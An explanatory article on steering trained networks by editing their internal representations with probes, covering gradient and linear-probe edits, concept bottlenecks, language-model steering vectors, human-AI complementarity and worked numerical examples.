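# Human steering of trained agents and classifiers by editing their internal representations

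## The problem of telling a trained network something it missed

Representation editing is a family of methods for changing what a trained neural network does by changing the numbers it computes internally, without changing its weights or inputs. One use is to give the network a fact that it missed but a person knows. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) introduces this use with the example of a self-driving car controlled by a neural network. The network fails to detect a nearby car that a person can plainly see, and the person can't tell it about the car because it accepts only camera images. Tucker and colleagues propose writing "there is another car nearby" into the network's internal state and letting the rest of the network compute what follows from it.

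### Networks, representations and agents

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for a particular input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Training sets the weights. A network is frozen when its weights no longer change.

Tucker and colleagues write a network as two parts that meet at layer $k$. The first part turns the input $x$ into a representation, $z_k = M_{k-}(x)$, and the second turns the representation into an output, $y = M_{k+}(z_k)$. A person can therefore change $y$ by editing $z_k$, without changing $x$ or the weights. But $z_k$ may be a hundred or more numbers, and possibly none of them corresponds to "car", so it is hard to know what to edit. A probe links these numbers to properties, which are facts about the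 input that a person can state, such as "this is an animal" or "the cell to the left is blocked". The probe is a small model that learns to predict a property from the representation, and the next section explains how to use it to turn a property into an edit.

Two kinds of network recur below. A classifier assigns its input to a category, such as a species of bird. A policy maps an agent's observations to actions, such as go or stop. Agents often learn policies by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to favour those that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment. They often share a reward but observe different parts of the environment.

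### Human-assisted decision-making

Tucker and colleagues call their problem human-assisted decision-making, and they build it on a standard framework for agents that each observe only part of a common world. During training there are $N$ artificial agents and no people. The world is in some true state $S$, agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, and its policy $\pi_i$ picks an action. All agents share the reward

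$$R(S, \pi_1(o_1), \pi_2(o_2), \dots, \pi_N(o_N)).$$

At test time a person arrives with an observation $o_h$ of the same state. The task is to find a hybrid policy $h$ that takes the person's observation, the agent's observation and the agent's policy, and returns an action $a_i = h(o_h, o_i, \pi_i)$. If the person assists agent 1, a good $h_1$ is one that makes

$$R(S, h_1(o_h, o_1, \pi_1), \pi_2(o_2), \dots, \pi_N(o_N))$$

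as large as possible.

Suppose two cars approach an intersection, and $S$ contains both of their positions. Because of a sensor fault, the first car's observation $o_1$ shows an empty road, and its frozen driving network $\pi_1$ returns "go". The second car's policy $\pi_2$ also returns "go" from its own observation $o_2$. The cars collide and $R$ is 0. The person's observation $o_h$ includes the second car. A hybrid policy that uses $o_h$ returns "stop" for the first car until the second has passed, so both get through and $R$ is positive. A policy that always returned "stop" would also avoid the collision, but the first car would never cross.

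The two extreme hybrid policies are trivial: $h$ can return the agent's original choice, $\pi_i(o_i)$, without using the person's input, or it can leave the driving entirely to the person. The problem is interesting only when neither is best, for instance when the person can see the other car but can't estimate the braking distance well, which the network has learned to allow for. Because $h$ takes the policy $\pi_i$ itself as an argument, and not just the action it recommends, it can also change something inside the network. In ordinary supervisory control, a person monitors a machine's output and decides when to step in. Tucker and colleagues reverse the roles, so that the person contributes an observation and the agent's policy still produces the decision.

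The formulation has no separate term for a person's mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one such mistake in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hit. The developers had built a working channel for the kind of fact that concerns Tucker and colleagues, one that a person states and a machine acts on, but the person's answer was wrong. Representation editing is meant for the larger set of facts that no developer wrote a question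 for in advance, but it also depends on the person answering correctly.

### Ways to pass the knowledge on

Editing the representation is one of several ways a person could respond to the missed car. These options differ mainly in what the person has to know and how long the change lasts.

| Method | What the person must supply | What the system must have | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
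| Correct the input | The sensor data that the missing fact would have produced | An input that people can alter | One input |
| Override the output | The right action | A manual control | One action |
| Instruct in words | A clear sentence | A network trained to act on language | As long as the sentence stays in the input |
| Retrain | Many examples with correct answers | Training code and computing time | Indefinitely |
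| Change selected weights | The fact to store | Access to the weights and an editing algorithm | Until someone restores the old weights |
| Edit the representation | The value of a property | Access to the activations, a probe, and later layers that use the property | One run of the network, unless repeated |

The most literal remedy is to correct the input. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes test datasets for models that predict human-readable concepts, gives the example of a detector that fails to find dots in an image. The user can digitally enhance the dots until the detector picks them up. This is easy with dots, but correcting the input for the missed car would mean painting a vehicle into every camera frame at the right size and place, and keeping it consistent with any other sensors. A person can say "there is a car on the left" in a second but cannot make those edits.

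Overriding a network's output requires nothing from the network, and it is hard to improve on when the person knows the right action, such as braking when a collision is a second away. It is less useful when the person knows a relevant fact but not the right action. Tucker and colleagues give an example in a grid world where a "parent" agent has to reach a "child" agent without running into obstacles. A person who sees an obstacle but doesn't know where the child is cannot tell the parent whether to go above or below it. The person can still report the obstacle, and the agent's policy can combine that report with what it has learned about the child's location.

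Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the same argument for medicine. They concede that a doctor could overrule a diagnostic network, but argue that the relation between clinical findings and the target is often nonlinear and may be unknown to the doctor. This is fair in general, but it fits their own chest X-ray experiment less well. There the network predicts whether the image contains any finding, and a doctor who has just marked a fracture already knows the answer. Editing the network's representations offers more over overriding its output when the stated property is further from the final decision.

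Many robots and driving systems now run on vision-language-action models, networks that take images and a written instruction and return movements. A person can therefore give such a network a correction in words, but the network may not use it. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected failed attempts at simulated robot tasks and reran each one from the same starting state. One rerun changed only the random seed. Another kept the seed and added a correction of one or two sentences, which a separate AI model had written after processing a video of the failure. A third added the same correction with its content reversed. Across three general-purpose models and 390 failures, the rerun with a new seed succeeded in 28.2% of cases, the one with the correction in 12.8% and the one with the reversed correction in 11.8%.

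The comparison with the retry is somewhat unfair to the corrections, because they were tested on a seed that had already led to failure. The comparison with the reversed advice avoids this problem, and it shows a difference of one percentage point. After Park and colleagues retrained models on instructions that described each stretch of movement, the robots moved in the direction named by a correction in about 84% of episodes, up from about 53%, where chance is 50%. Task success did not consistently rise. Most of this advice concerned how to move, so a plain statement of fact might have a different effect, but the experiment gives little reason to assume that a network with a language input will use what a person types.

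The evidence is thinner for driving. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that passenger instructions measurably changed the path a driving model planned, and that the effect varied with the phrasing and clarity of the instruction, but a changed path is not necessarily the right one. *Language2Drive* (2026) uses a stricter test. It runs the same traffic situation twice, with the same map, vehicles and random seed, and asks for a left turn in one run and for driving straight on in the other, so a system that ignores the instruction cannot pass both. These instructions still request an action, so the passenger must already have decided what the car should do.

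Retraining and weight editing suit a different kind of error. If a driving network regularly misses motorcycles at dusk, its developers should train it on motorcycles at dusk. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare ways of adapting language models. They note that full retraining is usually reliable on the target task but is expensive, needs a lot of data, is hard to reverse and is liable to damage other abilities. Weight editing costs less and changes a few selected weights to store a particular fact.

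Editing a network's weights can also do damage as the edits accumulate. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits one after another to a language model with seven billion weights. With the most cautious method, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was unchanged to four decimal places. But on facts that nobody had edited, a measure of how strongly the model favoured its remembered answer over a supplied document varied 36% less from fact to fact, so the model had lost part of its ability to distinguish reliable documents from unreliable ones. Three of the study's five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU, while the edits still registered as successful. Better algorithms avoid some of this damage. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), one class of editing methods preserved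 general language understanding after 10,000 edits. A better algorithm would hardly help with the missed car, because "There is a car nearby" is true for only a few seconds and a weight edit would still be in force when the road was clear.

Editing the representation suits this problem because it affects only the current run of the network. It doesn't change the weights, so stopping the edit undoes it. Ostermann and colleagues count this reversibility among the main attractions of steering, the branch of representation editing that developed around language models. They rate methods based on published findings and deliberately set aside differences in performance, so their comparison is a guide to what each method is suited for, but not evidence that steering works better.

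Editing also has three requirements. Someone must have access to the activations, which rules out most networks behind a commercial interface. Training a probe requires examples labeled for the property. And the network must already encode the property and use it, so an edit can't help a driving policy that never learned to react to other cars. Laguna and colleagues found that ordinary chest X-ray classifiers barely responded to edits until they had fine-tuned them for the purpose. The case for editing is therefore strongest when the person knows a temporary fact but not the best action, and the network would have acted well if it had detected the fact itself.

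### Concept bottleneck models

Developers can also build the channel in from the start with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its output from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines the model as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns a knee X-ray into values for concepts such as "bone spur" and $f$ turns those values into a grade of arthritis. A radiologist who recognises that the supposed bone spur is an artifact of the image can overwrite that one value, which is called a concept intervention, and $f$ recomputes the grade. The correction reaches the output because $f$ uses only the concept values. In a network that predicts the concepts alongside the diagnosis, overwriting them does not change the diagnosis. Training a concept bottleneck model requires concept labels for the training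 data, whereas the editing method of Laguna and colleagues works on a finished network with a small labelled set.

### Team accuracy and complementarity

All of these methods put a person and a model into a joint decision, and there are several ways to judge whether the result is any good. Team accuracy is the accuracy of the final decisions that the two make together. Complementarity is the stronger condition that the team does better than the person alone and also better than the model alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state it in terms of error: with losses $L_H$ for the human, $L_{AI}$ for the model and $L_{HAI}$ for the team on the same cases, complementarity holds when

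$$L_{HAI} < \min\{L_H, L_{AI}\}.$$

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, illustrate the idea with 25 invented cases. The model alone gets 13 wrong (48% accuracy), the person alone 15 (40%), and the team 9 (64%). The team shows complementarity because it is more accurate than either alone. The person could have solved 8 of the model's 13 errors, but the team corrects only 3 of those. It also solves 3 of the 5 cases that neither could solve alone, and gets 2 wrong that the model alone would have got right.

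Suppose instead that the person alone makes 7 errors rather than 15, while the team still makes 9. The team still beats the model by 16 percentage points, so an experiment that measured only the model before and after human help would look like a success. But the person alone would have reached 72%, so working with the model lowered accuracy by 8 points. The gain over the model came from adding a more accurate decision-maker.

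This is not rare in practice. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also included a result for the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI. However, in the experiments of *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), with more than 1,500 participants, every type of human-AI team outperformed both the person and the AI alone. Adding explanations of the AI's suggestions did not significantly improve on displaying only its confidence.

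Most of the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled do not report how well the AI performs alone. Studies of representation editing are more likely to omit how well the person performs alone, because many use a simulated human, a program that supplies correct property values in a person's place. Such a program can show that a network responds properly to a true statement, but it has no accuracy of its own at the task and so provides no value for $L_H$. Sometimes the missing result is obvious. A person who can tell a classifier that a photograph shows an animal can usually also tell it that the animal is a frog, and then has little need for the classifier.

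Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to differences in what the two partners know and in what they can do with it. At the intersection, each partner knows something the other doesn't if the person sees the second car and the network has speed and distance readings that the person lacks. If the person can see everything that matters, the network has no extra information to contribute, and a brake pedal would be enough. Ferrario and colleagues point out that the definition of complementarity doesn't consider the size of the gain or the effort needed to obtain it. An arrangement that prevents one collision in ten thousand crossings would therefore qualify even if someone had to watch every crossing.

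## How a probe turns a stated property into an edit

In the intersection example, Tucker and colleagues turn a person's statement that there is a car nearby into a change to the self-driving car's internal representation as follows.

1. Choose the layer $k$ that divides the frozen network into $M_{k-}$ and $M_{k+}$.
2. Run the first part on labelled inputs and store each representation together with the value of the property, as pairs $(z, s)$. For the missed car, $s$ is 1 if another car is near the intersection and 0 if not.
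3. Train a probe $p$ on these pairs to predict $s$ from $z$.
4. When the system is running and the person states a value $s'$, change $z$ into a new representation $z'$ for which the probe's output agrees with $s'$.
5. Run the remaining layers on the result, $y' = M_{k+}(z')$, and use $y'$ in place of $y$.

Developers do the first three steps once, in advance. The last two are repeated every time the network runs, for as long as the stated fact holds. A person can only state properties that have a trained probe, but adding another property requires a new probe, not a new network.

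The choice of layer matters because an early layer may not yet encode the property, and by a late layer the network may already have used it. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested edits at four layers of a language model, each meant to make it argue in one debating style and avoid another. Their score, which combines how often the edit worked with how strong the effect was, ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 and was highest near the middle of the network. The best step size rose from 0.7 at layer 4 to 25 at layer 27, so settings that suit one layer don't carry over to another. These results come from one pair of styles in one model.

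### Following the probe's gradient

The fourth step reuses the machinery that trains networks. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss $L$, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. During an edit the probe's weights stay fixed and the representation changes instead. Starting from $z' = z$, the update is

$$z' \leftarrow z' - \delta \, \nabla_{z'} L(p(z'), s').$$

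Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_{z'} L$ measures how fast the loss rises as the corresponding number in $z'$ increases. If the step size $\delta$ is small enough, subtracting $\delta$ times this gradient from $z'$ therefore lowers the loss and brings the probe's output closer to $s'$.

Tucker and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign, which must be a slip, because adding the gradient would raise the loss and move the representation away from the stated value. Their experiments also stop once the loss falls below 0.001, which would never happen if the updates raised it. They took the method from *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021), whose text describes it as gradient descent on the loss. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the same kind of update with a minus sign.

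The formula does not specify when to stop updating. Tucker and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of updates, 50 in their driving experiment and up to 600 in their image experiment, or earlier if the loss fell below 0.001. They used a step size of 0.1 with momentum, which carries 90% of each step into the next. Tucker, Qian and Levy instead continued until the loss had not improved for 5,000 consecutive updates, and got similar results when they lowered that number to 50.

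The usual loss for a yes-or-no probe is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the stated value, so a target loss of 0.001 requires a probability of 99.9%. The rule doesn't limit how far the edit can move the representation to reach that target.

### Limiting how far the representation moves

Laguna and colleagues put that limit into the objective. Ideally they would take the $z'$ nearest to $z$ for which the probe's output equals the stated concept values $c'$ exactly. A probe that outputs probabilities never quite reaches 0 or 1, however, so for a yes-or-no concept this version has no solution. They minimise a relaxed objective instead:

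$$\lambda \, L(q(z'), c') + d(z, z').$$

Here $q$ is the probe, which predicts all the concepts at once, and $d$ is a distance, which is Euclidean in most of the experiments. The first term penalizes disagreement with the person, and the second penalizes changes to the representation. $\lambda$ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. With a small $\lambda$, the edit stays close to what the network computed but may be too weak for the stated value to have an effect. With a large $\lambda$, the probe's output matches the statement almost perfectly, but $z'$ may be unlike any representation the later layers received in training, and the edit may alter properties the person never mentioned.

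Laguna and colleagues point out that $c'$ can be the true concept values or what the person believes they are. The objective is the same in both cases, so $\lambda$ also determines how far a mistaken statement moves the representation.

### The smallest edit for a linear probe

For a linear probe, the simplest kind, we can compute the edit exactly, without repeated updates. The probe multiplies each number in $z$ by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant $b$. The total is the logit, $w \cdot z + b$, which the function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a logit of 2 gives 88%.

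Suppose the edited representation should have logit $t$, and should be as close to $z$ as possible. Any change to $z$ splits into a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to it. The second part makes the change longer without affecting $w \cdot z'$, so the smallest edit leaves it out and has the form $z' = z + \alpha w$. Putting this into $w \cdot z' + b = t$ gives

$$w \cdot z + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2 + b = t,$$

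and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$z' = z + \frac{t - w \cdot z - b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, $z = (0, 0)$, and a probe for "car nearby" has $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$. The logit is $-5$, so the probe assigns a probability of 0.7% to a car being nearby. The person says there is one, and the target logit is $t = 2$. The logit has to rise by 7, and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 9 + 16 = 25$, so $\alpha = 7/25 = 0.28$ and $z' = (0.84, 1.12)$. The new logit is $3 \times 0.84 + 4 \times 1.12 - 5 = 2$, which matches the target. The representation has moved a distance of 1.4.

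A single gradient step of size 0.1 from the same starting point falls well short of the target. For the stated value "yes", the gradient of the loss is $-(1 - \sigma(-5))\,w$, or about $(-2.98, -3.97)$, and subtracting a tenth of it gives $z' = (0.30, 0.40)$. This raises the logit to about $-2.5$ and the probability to 7.5%. The next three steps raise the probability to 45%, 76% and 85%, and the fifth raises it past the target to 89%. Each step goes in the direction of $w$, so for a linear probe the gradient method and the exact formula differ only in where they stop. With the misprinted plus sign, the first step would have lowered the probability from 0.7% to 0.06%.

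Continuing until the loss is below 0.001 takes about 400 such steps without momentum and moves the representation 2.4 units instead of 1.4. Minimizing the objective of Laguna and colleagues can move the representation to any point along the same line, depending on $\lambda$. With Euclidean distance, $\lambda \approx 1.68$ reproduces the edit to logit 2, and $\lambda = 10$ moves the representation further, to a logit of 3.9. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.2, the optimum is to leave the representation unchanged, so the person's statement has no effect.

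Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, prove the same formula for language models, with an allowed range in place of a single target. If the probe's output is already within the range, the edit is zero. Otherwise, the edit moves the representation to the nearest edge of the range. They apply the formula separately at each layer they edit, so each edit is the smallest possible for its layer, but the edits together may not be the smallest for the whole network. They distinguish this method from ordinary steering because it guarantees that the probe's output will be within the allowed range. The text the model writes still depends on how later layers process the edited representation.

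### Adding a direction and setting a projection

Much work on steering language models uses something simpler still, which is to add the same vector to every representation:

$$z' = z + \alpha v.$$

The steering direction $v$ is often the average representation of examples with the property minus the average of examples without it. This difference points the same way as the weights of a linear probe if both groups are spread around their averages by the same amount in every direction. If some numbers in $z$ vary more than others, or vary together, the two directions differ because only the probe's weights account for that variation.

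Even when the directions agree, adding a fixed amount is right only for some inputs. In the worked example, the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ with $\alpha = 1.4$ gives exactly the edit from the formula, but it raises every input's logit by 7. An input that starts at 1 ends at 8, far beyond the target, and one that starts at $-12$ only reaches $-5$, so the probe's output is still a confident "no".

Setting the projection avoids this. The projection of $z$ on a direction $v$ of length 1 is the amount of $v$ that $z$ contains, $v \cdot z$, and the edit replaces it with a chosen value $m$:

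$$z' = z + (m - v \cdot z)\, v.$$

With $v = w / \lVert w \rVert$ and $m = (t - b)/\lVert w \rVert$, this is the linear probe edit for every input. In the example, $m = 1.4$. Setting $m = 0$ removes the component along $v$, which is called directional ablation. Ablation differs from stating that the property is absent, because it sets the logit to $b$. In the example $b = -5$, so the probe's output is a firm "no", but with $b = 0$ the probe would give the property a probability of 0.5.

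An edit can also keep a fixed direction and vary only in strength. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) train a coefficient that depends on the context, and report that this consistently beats a fixed strength across a range of models and benchmarks. The linear probe edit also adapts its strength to each input, but computes it from a formula, with no further training.

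These additions usually change both the length and direction of $z$. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates the two in seven language models and four sets of concepts. Probes given only a representation's direction did nearly as well as probes given the full representation, while probes given only its length did little better than chance. This suggests rotating the representation without changing its length, although the paper argues that length still matters and may affect how much a representation can carry.

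*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes an edit of this kind called COAST. It keeps the length of the representation, sets the cosine of the angle between the representation and the steering direction to a chosen value, and picks the result that meets both conditions while disturbing other features least. COAST generally gives a different result from the probe edit, and it gives no result in the worked example because $z$ has length zero and therefore no direction.

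With a non-linear probe, the direction of the edit depends on the input, so no fixed vector reproduces the edit. A single gradient step still adds a vector, but that vector must be recomputed for each $z$, and an edit made over many steps can follow a curved path.

### From explaining networks to correcting them

The method grew out of attempts to explain networks. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know how much a concept such as "striped" matters when an image classifier recognises a zebra. They collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, recorded the representations of both at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector is the vector at right angles to the boundary between the two groups, which makes it the $w$ of a linear probe. They then computed

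$$S = \nabla h(z) \cdot v,$$

where $h(z)$ is the network's score for "zebra" and $v$ is the concept activation vector scaled to length 1. $S$ measures how fast the score rises as the representation begins to move towards "striped". As a derivative, it describes an infinitely small move, so the method measures a network's sensitivity to a concept without producing an edited representation to run the network on.

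Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of pictures yields a vector. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its effect was consistent. They also used the vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, and pinstripes ranked highest. The vector encoded the clothes along with the job, so an edit along it would probably add both.

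Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to correct an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries an internal state forward. They tested whether it gives the right form of a verb a higher probability than the wrong one when other words separate the verb from its subject, as in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". For this sentence, the unedited network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability. They trained probes to predict from the internal state whether the verb should be singular or plural. Just after the network read the subject, they moved its internal state one gradient step of size 0.5 towards the correct answer, then let the network continue. It then gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability than "suggest".

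Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense. The test set is small, with 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so the gains amount to three more correct answers out of 41 and 18 out of 369. The edit's lasting effect is better evidence. Several words later, probes could still read the correct grammatical number more easily, including from parts of the network that the edit had not directly changed. The correct answers came from the test set's labels, so the human was simulated.

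Tucker, Qian and Levy extended the method from one step to thousands, and from a linear probe to networks of two and three layers. They tested it on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, using sentences with two possible structures. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the gap takes "was" if only the dog is falling and "were" if the boy is falling too. They edited the representation towards each structure and compared BERT's predictions. The 2022 work on agents uses the same algorithm to edit representations of facts about the world instead of grammatical structure.

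Li and colleagues made a similar edit in a small language model they had trained on lists of legal Othello moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They trained non-linear probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's representations. They then changed one square in the representation, for example from white to black, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. A single edit in the middle of the network was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also draw on representations of earlier moves, which still encode the old board, so they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards. The average number of wrong predictions, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, fell from 2.68 to 0.12. It fell just as sharply on boards that no legal game can reach.

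Linear probes had error rates above 20% in this experiment, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than its colour, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached accuracies of more than 99%. Adding one probe direction at each layer left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. For erasing a disc, it left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

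When people correct a network, the property they would naturally state may not be the one the network encodes. For example, a program must translate "that square is black" into "that square is mine" before it works as a simple edit. A non-linear probe can sometimes do the translation itself, but the edit is then more complicated.

### Newer edits in language models

The evidence for using non-linear probes to edit writing style is mixed. Oozeer and colleagues trained a classifier with two hidden layers to recognise several styles, then used its gradient to move the representation towards wanted styles and away from unwanted ones. When they edited one layer in one step, this method beat adding an average difference in 14 of 15 comparisons. For a single tone in one model, it raised a separate classifier's probability for the requested tone by 0.37, against 0.11 for the simpler method. For three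 tones at once, the increases were only 0.09 and 0.04. The separate classifier had the same design as the one that guided the edits, which may have favoured the gradient method, and a language model judge agreed with it about which method won in only 10 of 15 cases. When all layers were edited at once, neither method outperformed the other.

They also tried an edit without a step size, for removing a style. It computes the gradient $g$ of the classifier's score for the unwanted style and reverses the part of $z$ that lies along it:

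$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{z \cdot g}{g \cdot g}\, g.$$

This beat directional ablation for six of ten debating styles but did worse for most conversational tones.

More recent methods learn the whole path of the edit. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that takes a representation and a description of a concept and returns the direction to move next. Following these directions in small steps produces the edited representation. The learned paths curve and differ between words, which is evidence against the assumption that one fixed vector can represent a concept. On AxBench, a benchmark of concepts for steering language models, this was the first learned method to consistently outperform a simple request in the prompt, including for concepts outside its training data. *UniSteer* (2026) uses similar learned paths but starts from two descriptions, one of the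 text as it is and one of the text as it should be. It moves part of the way backwards along the path for the first description, then forwards along the path for the second. The distance it moves back sets the strength of the edit.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, come closest to letting a person state any property, without training a probe for each one. They train two language models together, one to turn a representation into a written description and the other to turn a description back into a representation. To make an edit, a person changes the description, for instance by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" where it mentions a rhyme the model is about to use. The second language model converts both versions into representations, and the difference between the two is the vector to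 add.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used such edits to shorten the reasoning of a model that often rechecks its own work. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to start a check, Vitenko rewrote the description of the model's state to predict that the solution would continue instead. Vitenko averaged the 35 resulting differences into one fixed direction and added it at paragraph breaks in other problems. On a test of school mathematics, this cut output length by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points because the fixed direction also suppressed checks that were needed. The descriptions are also imprecise. Representations rebuilt from them captured 63% of the variation in the originals on ordinary web and chat text, but only 30% on reasoning text. Vitenko did not test whether plain hand-written sentences, with no description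 of the model's state, would have worked as well.

### Data, running time and access

The methods differ far more in the preparation they need than in the work they do for each edit.

| Method | Data for preparation | Work for each edit |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference, as Oozeer and colleagues ran it | 100 pairs of contrasting examples | One vector addition |
| Concept activation vector (Kim and colleagues) | As few as 30 pictures of the concept, plus random pictures | One vector addition, if used as an edit |
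| Exact linear edit (Cheng and Amo Alonso) | 2,010 sentence pairs for choosing a language, 30,000 texts for toxicity | One projection and one addition per layer |
| Gradient edit (Tucker, Qian and Levy) | 5,000 sentences with known structure | Under a minute alone, under a second each in batches of 80 |
| Relaxed objective (Laguna and colleagues) | A small validation set with concept labels | Seconds on a graphics processor |
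| Non-linear classifier (Oozeer and colleagues) | About 1,000 questions | One pass forwards and one backwards through the classifier per step |
| Edited descriptions (Vitenko) | About 900,000 text positions for the two language models, then one solution | One vector addition |

These figures come from different tasks, so they indicate orders of magnitude, not a ranking. The amount of data needed also depends on how fine-grained the property is. Nanda and colleagues needed about 100,000 games before their linear probes for all 64 squares stopped improving.

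An edit that takes a minute would be useless in a car, but most of that time comes from the rule of waiting for 5,000 updates without progress before stopping. If at least 5,000 updates take a minute, each takes at most 12 milliseconds. Fifty updates would therefore take at most 0.6 seconds on the same desktop computer, and a linear probe avoids even that delay.

Oozeer and colleagues' method does take several orders of magnitude more computation than adding a vector, as they say, but adding a vector takes almost none. For the smallest model they used, with about three billion weights, ten gradient steps through the classifier take around 17 million multiplications per word, or about half a percent of what the model itself needs. Finding the right step size takes more computation. For every combination of styles, they ran a 12-round search in which another language model rated whether the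 edited text still made sense, and they kept the largest step that passed. They needed the search because their loss keeps falling as long as the classifier's score rises, so the loss alone can't be used to decide when to stop.

Editing requires access to the network's activations but not its training code or training data, because the gradient passes only through the probe. However, a probe fits only one layer of one network, and retraining the network may make the probe useless. Vitenko partly overcame this limitation by fitting linear maps between models of the same family. A direction built in a model with 1.7 billion weights shortened the output by 30 to 35% in models with up to 235 billion weights, after Vitenko retuned its strength for each model.

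## Why an edit can satisfy the probe and leave behaviour unchanged

The person wants the car to stop, but an edit ends when the probe's output matches the person's judgement. The later layers receive only the edited representation, not the probe's output, and three things can keep them from acting on it as intended. The network may not use the property, even though a probe can read it. It may use a different copy of the property from the one the probe reads. Or the edit may produce a representation unlike any the later layers received in training, so that their response has little to do with the property.

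The remedy depends on why the edit failed. If the network doesn't use the property, developers have to retrain it. If the edit changed the wrong copy of the property, using a different probe can fix it. If the edit pushed the representation outside its normal range, it needs a limit or a better path.

### A property stored twice

Suppose a driving network's representation has two numbers, each encoding whether a car is nearby (1 for yes, −1 for no). The network has missed a nearby car, so $z = (-1, -1)$. The later layers use only the first number and stop the vehicle if it is positive. The probe has learned to use only the second, with weights $w = (0, 2)$ and bias $b = 0$. Its logit is −2, so it gives a 12% probability that a car is nearby.

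The person says there is a car, and the target logit is 2. The smallest edit that reaches it is

$$z' = (-1, -1) + \frac{2 - (-2)}{4}\,(0, 2) = (-1, 1).$$

The probe's output is now 88%, and the car drives on, because the first number is still −1.

A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ also starts from a logit of −2. It gives the same output as the other probe on every natural input, because the two numbers always agree. But its edit is

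$$z' = (-1, -1) + \frac{2 - (-2)}{2}\,(1, 1) = (1, 1),$$

and the car stops. No accuracy test on ordinary data can tell the two probes apart.

| Weights of the probe | Representation after the edit | What the car does | Does the network produce such a representation itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | Drives on | No |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Stops | Yes |
| (2, 0) | (1, −1) | Stops | No |

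In the last row, the probe happens to read the copy that controls whether the car stops. Editing that copy stops the car but leaves the two numbers inconsistent, which would matter if another layer read the unedited one.

### Spreading the probe's weights with dropout

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in language models, and Tucker and colleagues describe it in image classifiers. Both papers propose a dropout probe as the remedy. During training, a dropout layer sets a different random part of the probe's input to zero for each batch of examples.

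With a dropout rate of 50%, a probe that reads only the second number has to guess half the time, when dropout masks that number. A probe that reads both has to guess only a quarter of the time, when dropout masks both. For the weights in the example, the average loss is 0.41 for $(0, 2)$ and 0.36 for $(1, 1)$. Of all pairs of weights that add up to 2, equal weights give the lowest loss, so training moves the probe towards them. Dropout is off when the edit is computed, so the gradient reaches every number the probe has learned to use.

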